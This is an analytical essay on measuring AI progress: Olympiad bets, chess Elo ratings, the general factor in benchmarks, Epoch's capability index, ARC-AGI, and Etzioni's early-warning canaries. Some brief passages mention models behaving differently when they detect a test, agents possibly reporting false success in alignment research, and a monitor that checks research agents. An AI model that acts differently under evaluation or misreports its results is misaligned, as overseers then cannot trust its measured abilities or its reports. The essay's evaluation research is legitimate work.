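In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general language model had scored 35 points, enough for gold. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limit. Both failed on the sixth problem. The comparison with AlphaProof is imperfect because the problems, and probably the computing power, were different. Google had also given its model good solutions to learn from and some general hints about Olympiad problems. Even so, AlphaProof could only prove formal statements, while the 2025 models belonged to the same family as those people were using to write software and summarise contracts.

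### The odds on a gold medal

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky had put numbers on this milestone years earlier. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 and 4% that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold at least 16%. Christiano worked out what each outcome would be worth as evidence about whose judgement to trust, in bits, where one bit doubles the odds:

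$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

A gold medal would count as one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, and no gold medal would count as about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's. Christiano later accepted that observers might reasonably change their views by less than this, because neither man had thought about the question for long.

He also wrote in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI ability, from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so someone who started at 10% and gave the medal the same weight would go to 18%. A silver or bronze would not have changed his estimates at all, so by his own account he had no reason to revise them after the 2024 result, only after the 2025 one.

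Christiano also listed questions that a gold medal would leave open. Few people had worked on proving theorems by machine, so a sudden success there would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields that attract heavy investment. The post has no similar list from Yudkowsky. Christiano thought a gold would lend some support to Yudkowsky's belief that the future is hard to predict. Yudkowsky also thought a gold was unlikely, and gave it a 16% chance.

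The bet was a flawed test of general ability because it counted a gold medal won by any sort of AI. One commenter, who had won a silver medal and served on the jury of a similar contest, thought that a dedicated AI might have scored 35 points on the 2015 problems while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth. Yudkowsky would then have won the bet through a machine as specialized in mathematics as Deep Blue was in chess. In fact, general models won the gold, which is more informative than the bet required. Christiano has since confirmed that Yudkowsky's side won, though another commenter admitted losing track of which views the bet was meant to separate.

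### Language models at the chessboard

Chess can also be a test in the opposite direction. Specialised programs mastered it decades ago, so researchers can see how well a general language model plays a game that nobody designed it to play.

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If A is rated $R_A$ and B is rated $R_B$, A's expected share of the points is

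$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

At the end of 2025, most large language models played chess poorly. In the tests reported in *LLM CHESS* (2025), only OpenAI's o3 did better than the average chess.com user, who is rated about 611. The site's top player, Magnus Carlsen, is rated 2839.

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, had leading models of February 2026 play one another, 40 games to a pair. The models had no chess software and no list of legal moves. If a model proposed an illegal move it could try again, but a fourth illegal attempt lost it the game. The researchers set the weakest model at zero, so these ratings cannot be compared with human ones:

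| Model | Rating within Game Arena |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 |
| o3 | 1009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 |
| Grok 4 | 773 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 |

By the formula, Gemini 3 Pro should take about 86% of the points against o3. The ranking of the other models is odd if chess measures general ability. GPT-5.2 came out below o3, an older model from the same company. Claude Opus 4.5 was near the bottom although it was among the best models of its time at programming, so a model can evidently do badly at chess and well at much else.

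By October 2026 the best general models had reached a strong amateur level at chess. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 and Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201, on a scale where the median grandmaster is at 2730. The three studies used different rating scales and conditions, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. However, *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* cites an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, far above nearly all the models in *LLM CHESS*. The most likely reason is the format, since continuing the written record of a game is much closer to a model's training than discussing a position and then naming a move.

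Purpose-built chess models remain well ahead of general-purpose ones. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a language model trained on chess that reached a rating of about 2630. A smaller model in the same comparison, trained on games in which the strong player always had White, was rated about 2000 with White but 1301 overall. Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN by joining a chess network to a small language model. QUEEN explains the positions that would follow its best candidate moves, combines these explanations into one for the current position, and trains on the result. This is AlphaGo Zero's training loop carried out in words. Seven rounds raised QUEEN's rating from 1782 to 2697. Gemini-3.1-Pro's expected score against it is about 5% of the points.

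QUEEN can also explain its play in English, and its training included basic questions of the kind Davis said Deep Blue could not answer, such as which pieces attack a given square. But it is still a chess program and could not help with a contract or a proof.

The models in Game Arena were weaker at chess, but they also played poker and Werewolf, a game of deception for eight players, and only the written instructions changed between games. No earlier champion could have switched games like this. But professional poker players helped write the poker instructions, which told each model what strategy to start from and when to depart from it.

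### A rule for narrow successes

These cases suggest that success at one task is evidence of general ability to the extent that developers did not build the system for that task and it also succeeds at others.

| Success | Purpose-built? | Same system able elsewhere? | Evidence of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov | Yes | No | Almost none |
| AlphaZero masters three board games | Partly, since the method was general | No, each network played one game | Some for the method, little for any one network |
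| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reach silver | Yes | No | Little |
| Language models reach gold | Only slightly | Yes | Considerable |
| QUEEN plays like a grandmaster | Yes | No | Little |
| Language models become strong amateurs at chess | Apparently not | Yes | Some |

The rule works well for Deep Blue, and it explains why Gemini's rating of 2201 can be better evidence of general ability than QUEEN's 2697. It is harder to apply to AlphaZero. Anyone who looked only at the trained networks would have dismissed it, but AlphaProof used the method behind them seven years later. A forecaster should therefore consider the method as well as the system, and Yudkowsky was right to be interested in AlphaGo Zero's design even though the program could only play Go.

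Claude Opus 4.5's chess shows that a failure cannot be interpreted the same way as a success. Once people know that a model can write software, prove theorems and play poker, a good result at chess adds little to their estimate of how broad its abilities are. A single success is most informative before anyone has tested the system widely.

Outsiders cannot tell how much a "general" model's training has prepared it for chess or Olympiad problems, because companies rarely publish their training data and any large collection of text contains many chess games and Olympiad solutions. One remedy is to test models on games and puzzles that did not exist when they were trained. The AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, based his ARC-AGI tests on this idea.

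## Do scores on many tests together measure general ability?

A good score on one test may reflect only what the developers trained the model for, so forecasters often look at many tests together. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Such tables have become common because a model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at programming and science questions too. This pattern suggests general ability, but it could have other explanations.

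### Why scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people's test scores. People who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, was the reason. The average correlation between human mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. They started with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face, removed near-copies until 591 were left, and compared scores on 12 tests of subjects such as arithmetic, law, medicine and reading. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for hidden quantities that could account for a set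 of correlations. If $\lambda_i$ is the correlation between test $i$ and the general factor, that factor accounts for

$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12}\lambda_i^2 = \frac{7.87}{12} \approx 66\%$$

of the variation in scores. For people the figure is usually 40% to 50%.

Some of the difference comes from the tests. A model can answer ten thousand questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less random error than a person's. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than for people. The tests were also narrower than a test battery for people, with nothing on spatial ability or short-term memory. Most of the models were small, so the study gives little direct evidence about the leading systems. But *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar pattern in 156 models and ten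 widely used benchmarks, where one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

Release dates can also produce correlations. Suppose companies improved their models' algebra and French every year by completely separate work. A 2025 model would beat a 2020 model at both, so the two skills would correlate strongly across models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, checked for this in 19 models and five benchmarks. One component accounted for 90% of the variation, and for 77% after he removed the steady improvement over time. So dates explain part of the pattern but apparently not most of it, though 19 models is a very small sample.

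### What a common factor does not prove

A general factor can appear even if no general ability exists. Godfrey Thomson raised this possibility against Spearman in 1916. To illustrate it, imagine that a mind consists of 100 small abilities that vary independently, and that each test draws equally on 50 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, and the correlation between them will be about

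$$\frac{25}{50} = 0.5$$

which is roughly the correlation between real human tests. A statistician would find a strong general factor in these scores, although it would only summarise the overlap.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes two possible worlds for language models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds.

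The post has some weak evidence for the contingent one. After the main component, the next largest pattern in Epoch's data separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They were better at tasks such as operating a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. This matches what Anthropic was known to be working on, and the improvement apparently did not carry over to everything else. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant.

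How useful average scores are as a warning sign depends heavily on which world we are in. In a deep world, a rising average on almost any broad set of tests means that models are also getting better at AI research, including parts of it that nobody tests. In a contingent world, a rising average shows progress only in what developers have worked on. Superintelligence could still come, but developers would have to work on each ability separately, at least until AI could do that work itself.

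A forecaster needs to know how high the best models score on the common factor and how quickly their scores are rising. The existence of a common factor alone is not a warning. Ilić and Gignac cite studies that found one in dogs and orangutans, and most of the models in their own sample were weak.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's Capabilities Index tries to put a number on this. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. If model $m$ has ability $C_m$, and benchmark $b$ has difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$, then

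$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

For example, take a benchmark with slope 0.1 and difficulty 140, and a model with ability 150:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1(150-140)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 73\%$$

A model with ability 140 would score 50%, because its ability equals the difficulty.

Epoch starts with only the scores and uses a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. This is useful because benchmarks quickly become too easy, and developers seldom run old ones on new models.

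The slope determines how soon a benchmark stops being useful as models improve. To raise its predicted score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain $2\ln 4/\alpha_b$ points of ability. That is about 13 points for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 points for WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. Near the top, a benchmark hardly separates models, which researchers call saturation. In the example above, going from 140 to 150 raises the score by 23 percentage points, while going from 180 to 190 raises it by only one.

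Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value is relative to those two. The values in the table come from Epoch's list of models, except the last, which comes from its September page on GPT-6 Astra. Values shift slightly whenever Epoch adds data.

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
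| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since September 2024 the best score has risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year. At that pace, if the best model today scores 50% on a benchmark with slope 0.1, the best model in a year would score 80%.

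The order of the leading models is less certain than the trend. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the scores of several rivals. The order can also differ between indexes. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but three points behind it on the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The two indexes use different scales, so that 65 can't be compared directly with a score of 167 on Epoch's index.

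### Why the index has no mark for superintelligence

Epoch AI's scale doesn't show how many points superintelligence would need. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. Epoch describes the absolute values as meaningless by themselves, and the scale has no maximum.

A mark for human level would give the scale a reference point, but it is hard to place because people and models often do well on different tests. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and would do little better than guess on PhD-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single number cannot represent both patterns. A mark for superintelligence would be even harder to place, since someone would need to know how a superintelligence scores on the tests.

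A superintelligence might not get a score, because Epoch includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's results fall between 10% and 90%. A system that answered nearly everything correctly would not qualify until someone wrote harder tests. The index can therefore be extended upwards only as fast as people or AI can write questions that the best systems still get wrong.

The index could also miss a system that was dangerous in one field. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own domain. As with the employment test, an AI that was superhuman only at AI research could look unremarkable.

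The index can show a change of pace. If AI began to speed up its own development, the line might bend upwards, and Epoch would see this within a few model releases. But the line already bent upwards in 2024, when developers introduced a new training method. A steeper line would therefore be a reason to look for the cause, and only some causes would be alarming.

A rough way to check how much the index covers is to find an unusual test and see whether its scores follow general capability, as the Epoch post suggests. Chess may be such a test, since few companies seem to train their language models to play it. Among the five models whose Game Arena ratings appear earlier, the rank correlation between chess rating and Epoch's index is only 0.3, compared with a median of 0.68 between Epoch AI's benchmarks from different categories. Claude Opus 4.5 is above o3 on the index but far below it at chess.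 Five models are too few to settle anything, but the result suggests that the index can be a poor guide to skills it doesn't test.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet thinks that adding up more scores cannot solve the problem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a benchmark measures skill, and that developers can produce skill at any task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. A student who has memorised ten thousand past exam answers may get the same mark as one who worked out the method from three examples, but only the second student is likely to cope when the examiner changes the questions.

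This is why Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Without the weights in his full formula, a system's intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the system's existing knowledge that helps with the task, and experience is the practice it had. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond that preparation. MuZero's ten years of continuous play for each Atari game would count heavily against it.

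Outsiders cannot calculate the denominator for a language model whose training data is secret. As a practical substitute, Chollet used a test that nobody could do much to prepare for.

His argument about what scores measure is convincing, but a forecaster may not need to measure intelligence as he defines it. If developers could train a system to be skilled enough at AI research, it would speed up that research whether or not it learned efficiently. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur quoted in the Epoch post, calls it a "trillion dollar" question how far developers can get by adding more kinds of task to the training data. That approach fails on problems so new that no data exists, which is where efficient learning matters most. Some of the most important research problems are probably of this kind.

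### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet published the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. In each pair, a hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require little knowledge beyond simple things such as counting, shapes and symmetry.

Language models did poorly on the puzzles for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, offered a grand prize of $600,000 in 2024. The best score in the contest rose from 33% to 55.5% that year, but nobody won the grand prize. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) said that the puzzles remaining unbeaten after five months of intense effort was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Shortly after the contest ended, a preview of OpenAI's o3 did remarkably well in private testing,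 as *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) recounts. Contestants had much less computing power than OpenAI, so their failure was weaker evidence than it had seemed. By 2026 the foundation had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, uses puzzles that combine several rules. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and that the winners scored 24%. Among commercial systems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq reached 54% at $30 per puzzle by having Gemini 3 Pro propose a solution, then check and revise it repeatedly. The software around a model and the money spent on each answer had become important factors in the score.

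ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the still grids with small interactive worlds. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its scoring was meant to compare how many actions people and AI systems need. Counting actions is closer to Chollet's definition than counting right answers is, because a player who learns quickly wastes fewer moves.

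People can solve every one of these worlds. The best AI score at launch was 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The two scores came from the same model run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, tracks what has happened and carries out the actions the model chooses. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which does not favour any company, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, meaning what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation said that it was not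 claiming Astra was AGI.

The lower score is the fair comparison with Claude Opus 5, and shows that the best result doubled in about six weeks. The higher score shows what a company can already get from the model with its own software, which is closer to how the company would use it. But some of the credit for the 99.9% belongs to the engineers who designed the software.

*ARC Prize 2025* describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers look for what current systems cannot do, so scores on a new version will start low, and this is no reason to think that superintelligence is far away. A high score later shows that developers have closed the gap the designers found, but other gaps may remain.

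Developers can also prepare for these tests to some extent. The foundation keeps some puzzles secret so that models can't memorise them, but *ARC Prize 2024* lists public tools that generate unlimited puzzles of the same kind. A company can train a model on those puzzles to improve its skill at ARC-AGI in the way Chollet described.

The speed of the change may be more informative than any of the scores. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years, while the best like-for-like score on ARC-AGI-3 passed 60% in less than six months. Part of the speed-up reflects effort, since more people were trying by then and prizes had grown from $20,000 in 2020 to $1.1 million in 2024, but the new version still did not give years of warning.

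### Scoring models against human abilities

A different approach is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and test for each of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its list on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

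| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and sound | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scores for separate abilities are more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, such as a story or a user's corrections from an earlier occasion. No ordinary educated adult has a gap like that. A single index such as Epoch's would not show it, because few of the usual benchmarks test memory over days or weeks.

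The total depends heavily on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding them up lets excellent mathematics make up for a lack of memory. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root (the geometric mean) would prevent this, but a single zero would make the whole result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0%, which would hide the large improvement between them.

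Equal weights are also hard to defend in a forecast. The hearing score includes rhythm and musical judgement, neither of which an AI needs for AI research. A system with no hearing could start an intelligence explosion even though it could score at most 90%. A lack of long-term memory looks like a much more serious handicap for a researcher, but it lowers the maximum score by the same 10 percentage points.

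It is also doubtful that the abilities that distinguish people from one another are the right ones for describing machines. Ilić and Gignac tried and failed to fit their 591 models to four abilities from the same theory. Reading and specialist knowledge merged into one factor, and reasoning did not separate from the general factor at all. They admit that their reasoning tests were not very good, so the failure is not decisive, but it suggests that a list of human abilities may divide a model's abilities in the wrong places.

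Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They leave out physical skills, and they do not claim to predict how much work AI will automate. People also apply their specification by hand, so two assessors could give the same model different scores. The main drawback of using the scale to warn of superintelligence is that it ends at the level of a well-educated adult. A system that scored 100% would already be at human level, with a memory as good as a person's and probably much better mathematics.

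The published totals are also out of date. GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, a larger gap than the one between o1 and GPT-5.

### When the tests are at fault

All these methods depend on construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is meant to measure. The five-minute Turing games largely lacked it as tests of intelligence. Combining many benchmarks reduces random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct a shared fault that pushes all the scores up.

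Leaked questions are a fault of that kind. The text that models learn from often includes published test questions with their answers, which can happen without any cheating by developers. Developers also tend to run benchmarks throughout development because, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes, the tests are relatively cheap and quick, and they naturally keep changes that raise the score. Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. If so, its index makes those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

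SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that has had both leaked and faulty questions. It gives a model a real software project with a description of a bug, then runs hidden tests on the model's repair. It is called "Verified" because in 2024 OpenAI had software developers check an older version of the benchmark and kept 500 problems that seemed sound. OpenAI audited the benchmark again in February 2026, concentrating on 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected correct repairs. For instance, a test might require a particular function name that the description never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

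About 82 of the 500 problems (16%) had these faults. If their hidden tests rejected every correct repair that differed from the original, a programmer who had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%. A higher score would then be better evidence of memory than of programming ability. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch rated it "Flawed".

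Mathematics tests also contain errors. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the three easier tiers of the original FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch publishes, and 40% for the hardest tier. Epoch has since issued a corrected version and rescales the old scores before using them in the index. These errors probably made models look weaker than they were, whereas leaked questions make them look stronger.

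Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are taking a test.

Even a sound test with secret questions can be a poor guide to how well an AI does useful work. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) points out that people originally designed benchmarks to compare methods for practical applications, and that the ambition to measure general intelligence came from elsewhere. Most benchmark questions are short and self-contained, with an answer that a computer can check, but most jobs don't consist of tasks like these.

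Claude Sonnet 3.7 scores 141.8 on Epoch's index, less than a point behind the best model available when it was released. Yet its discounts helped Anthropic's office shop lose money, even though no single step in running a small shop is as hard as the science questions it could answer. Newer models did better both in the shop and on the index, so the two are related, but Sonnet 3.7's index score didn't reveal the problem with discounts. Much stronger models have drawn a similar complaint. In December 2026 Zvi, in *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be highly intelligent but worse than earlier models in many of the ways that make a model useful, and he continued to use mostly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but GPT-6.2 Astra was level with the best on Epoch's index.

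## What happened to the early-warning milestones proposed in 2020 and 2021?

Instead of the Turing test or victories in games, Etzioni's 2020 article named four canaries to watch:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems
- cars that drive as well as people do
- AI doctors that can do the range of work human doctors do
- limited versions of the Turing test, such as a substantive dialogue with Alexa on a rich topic

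He said the list was only illustrative. In Stanford HAI's interview *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (October 2020), he said he had grown tired of speculative arguments about whether dangerous AI was far off or could arrive in five years. He wanted something closer to an experiment. If the canaries fell, AI would be closer than people had thought; otherwise, the danger would still be hypothetical and decades or even centuries away. At the time, he thought none had fallen.

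*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a way to choose such milestones without relying on one person's intuition.

### AI that sets its own learning problems

Etzioni considered "machine learning" a misleading term because people prepare the data and decide what an AI system should learn, and the machine does only the "last mile" of finding statistical patterns. He compared the term to saying that baby penguins fish, when their parents catch the fish and feed it to them. A human learner does much more than find patterns. For example, a teenager who wants to be independent of her parents might decide to learn to drive, take lessons, notice that she is bad at parallel parking and practise it at weekends.

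In the interview he defined the canary more precisely. A program would have to decide what to learn, label the data, and write the loss function, which is the formula for the errors that training reduces. Kokotajlo agreed in his LessWrong reply that an AI doing all this by itself would be a real warning, but thought it probably wouldn't happen within ten years. Six years later, AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision) could do part of this work.

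Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents the job of training bad behaviour out of small language models. They chose ten kinds of behaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each kind, the work went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed earlier research.
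2. Five others, built on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method, wrote the code and described the method in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor checked that the code did not copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark questions.
4. The code trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

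The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

For example, a method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed across three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't do well by improving one score and neglecting the others.

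For all ten behaviours, the agents' leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark they had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one after an average of about six hours of searching. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could test and revise roughly 150 methods while the researchers never saw how their ideas performed.

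In a comparison more relevant to the canary, the agents started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and chose their own starting point in another 30. Both sets did about equally well, so the agents did not seem to need a human to suggest a method.

The agents prepared the data and wrote the loss functions, which covers two of Etzioni's three requirements. About three-quarters of their methods used training text that the small model had generated itself, so nobody had to label it by hand. But people chose the ten behaviours and the benchmarks, and so decided what the models should learn. The agents' ideas were also rarely original. For the tendency to agree with users' mistakes, 98% of the methods followed the same approach, which built on published work.

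In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without benchmarks. They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent, which also ran on Opus 4.8. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differs from the data a model can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

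The agents managed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. But the human authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those the human authors had first tried, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers told them about many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents only added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to start again.

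Both studies mainly used the same model, so the different results most likely come from the scoring. Chen and colleagues' agents could keep trying until their score rose. In the other study, agents had to judge for themselves whether they had answered the question, and their judgement was poor.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. People who have spent months on a question may also prefer their own approach. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra, so a newer model might do better.

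In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues describe a danger in relying on agents where no benchmark exists. They point out that much of alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, consists of tasks with no clear standard of success. Agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that the next model was safe. An AI that set its own learning problems could likewise choose bad ones and report success.

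This milestone has therefore been partly met. Etzioni might say it hasn't been met at all, since people still chose the goals and no agent in either study wanted to learn anything the way his teenager did. Others might say it has been almost fully met, because choosing a goal takes a person a few minutes, while the agents did days of work.

This canary's main weakness as a warning is that an AI able to choose and solve its own learning problems well would already be doing AI research, so an intelligence explosion might have begun by then. Partial progress gives more notice. In a smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 helped to train a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8, by preparing its training data. Sonnet 5 could not change the training method. After about 60 hours, its best data brought the Opus model to 65% on a test of the ten behaviours, compared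 with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

### Cars that drive as well as people

Etzioni wanted companies to deploy limited self-driving cars as soon as the cars reduced accidents, but he said the milestone would be met only when cars reached human-level driving. He worried that an AI might fail catastrophically in unusual situations, such as when a person in a wheelchair crosses the street.

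Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other American cities. It reports far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause in the same areas. Even if those figures are right, they show only that the cars are safe where they operate. Waymo chooses those areas and maps them in advance, whereas a competent human driver can drive in an unfamiliar town.

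Deaths are harder to compare than injuries because they are rare. In the 2020 interview Etzioni gave a figure of 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, which makes one death per 75 million miles. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous as people, the probability that it would drive $n$ million miles without a death would be $e^{-n/75}$. For this to drop below 5%, the fleet would have to drive

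$$n = 75 \ln 20 \approx 225 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A change to the software partway through would also raise the question of whether the earlier miles still counted.

"Human-level" is also ambiguous. John Etchemendy, the philosopher who interviewed Etzioni, pointed out that a car could be much safer than people overall and still cause an accident that any attentive driver would have avoided. Etzioni's wheelchair example suggests that he meant unusual situations as well as averages, so the driving milestone is also partly met. Someone who cares only about injuries per mile might say that it has been fully met in the cities where the taxis run.

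Self-driving cars would be weak evidence about superintelligence even if they could drive everywhere. Engineers build driving systems for one task, so their success is more like Deep Blue's than that of a language model that turns out to be good at chess. A long delay would also be weak evidence, because rules, insurance and the cost of cars could keep driverless taxis out of most towns for years after the software was ready.

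### AI doctors

By 2020 AI could read some medical images better than doctors, but Etzioni dismissed this as a narrow part of a doctor's job. His AI doctor would also interview patients, consider complications, consult other doctors and cope with unanticipated circumstances.

Exam scores are poor evidence of this, because an exam question supplies the relevant facts. A doctor has to get them from a patient who may be frightened or forgetful, or who may leave out what matters most. Suppose that an AI correctly diagnoses 90% of cases from a full description, but can only get a full description from 60% of patients. If it fails with everyone else, it will correctly diagnose

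$$0.9 \times 0.6 = 54\%$$

of the people who consult it.

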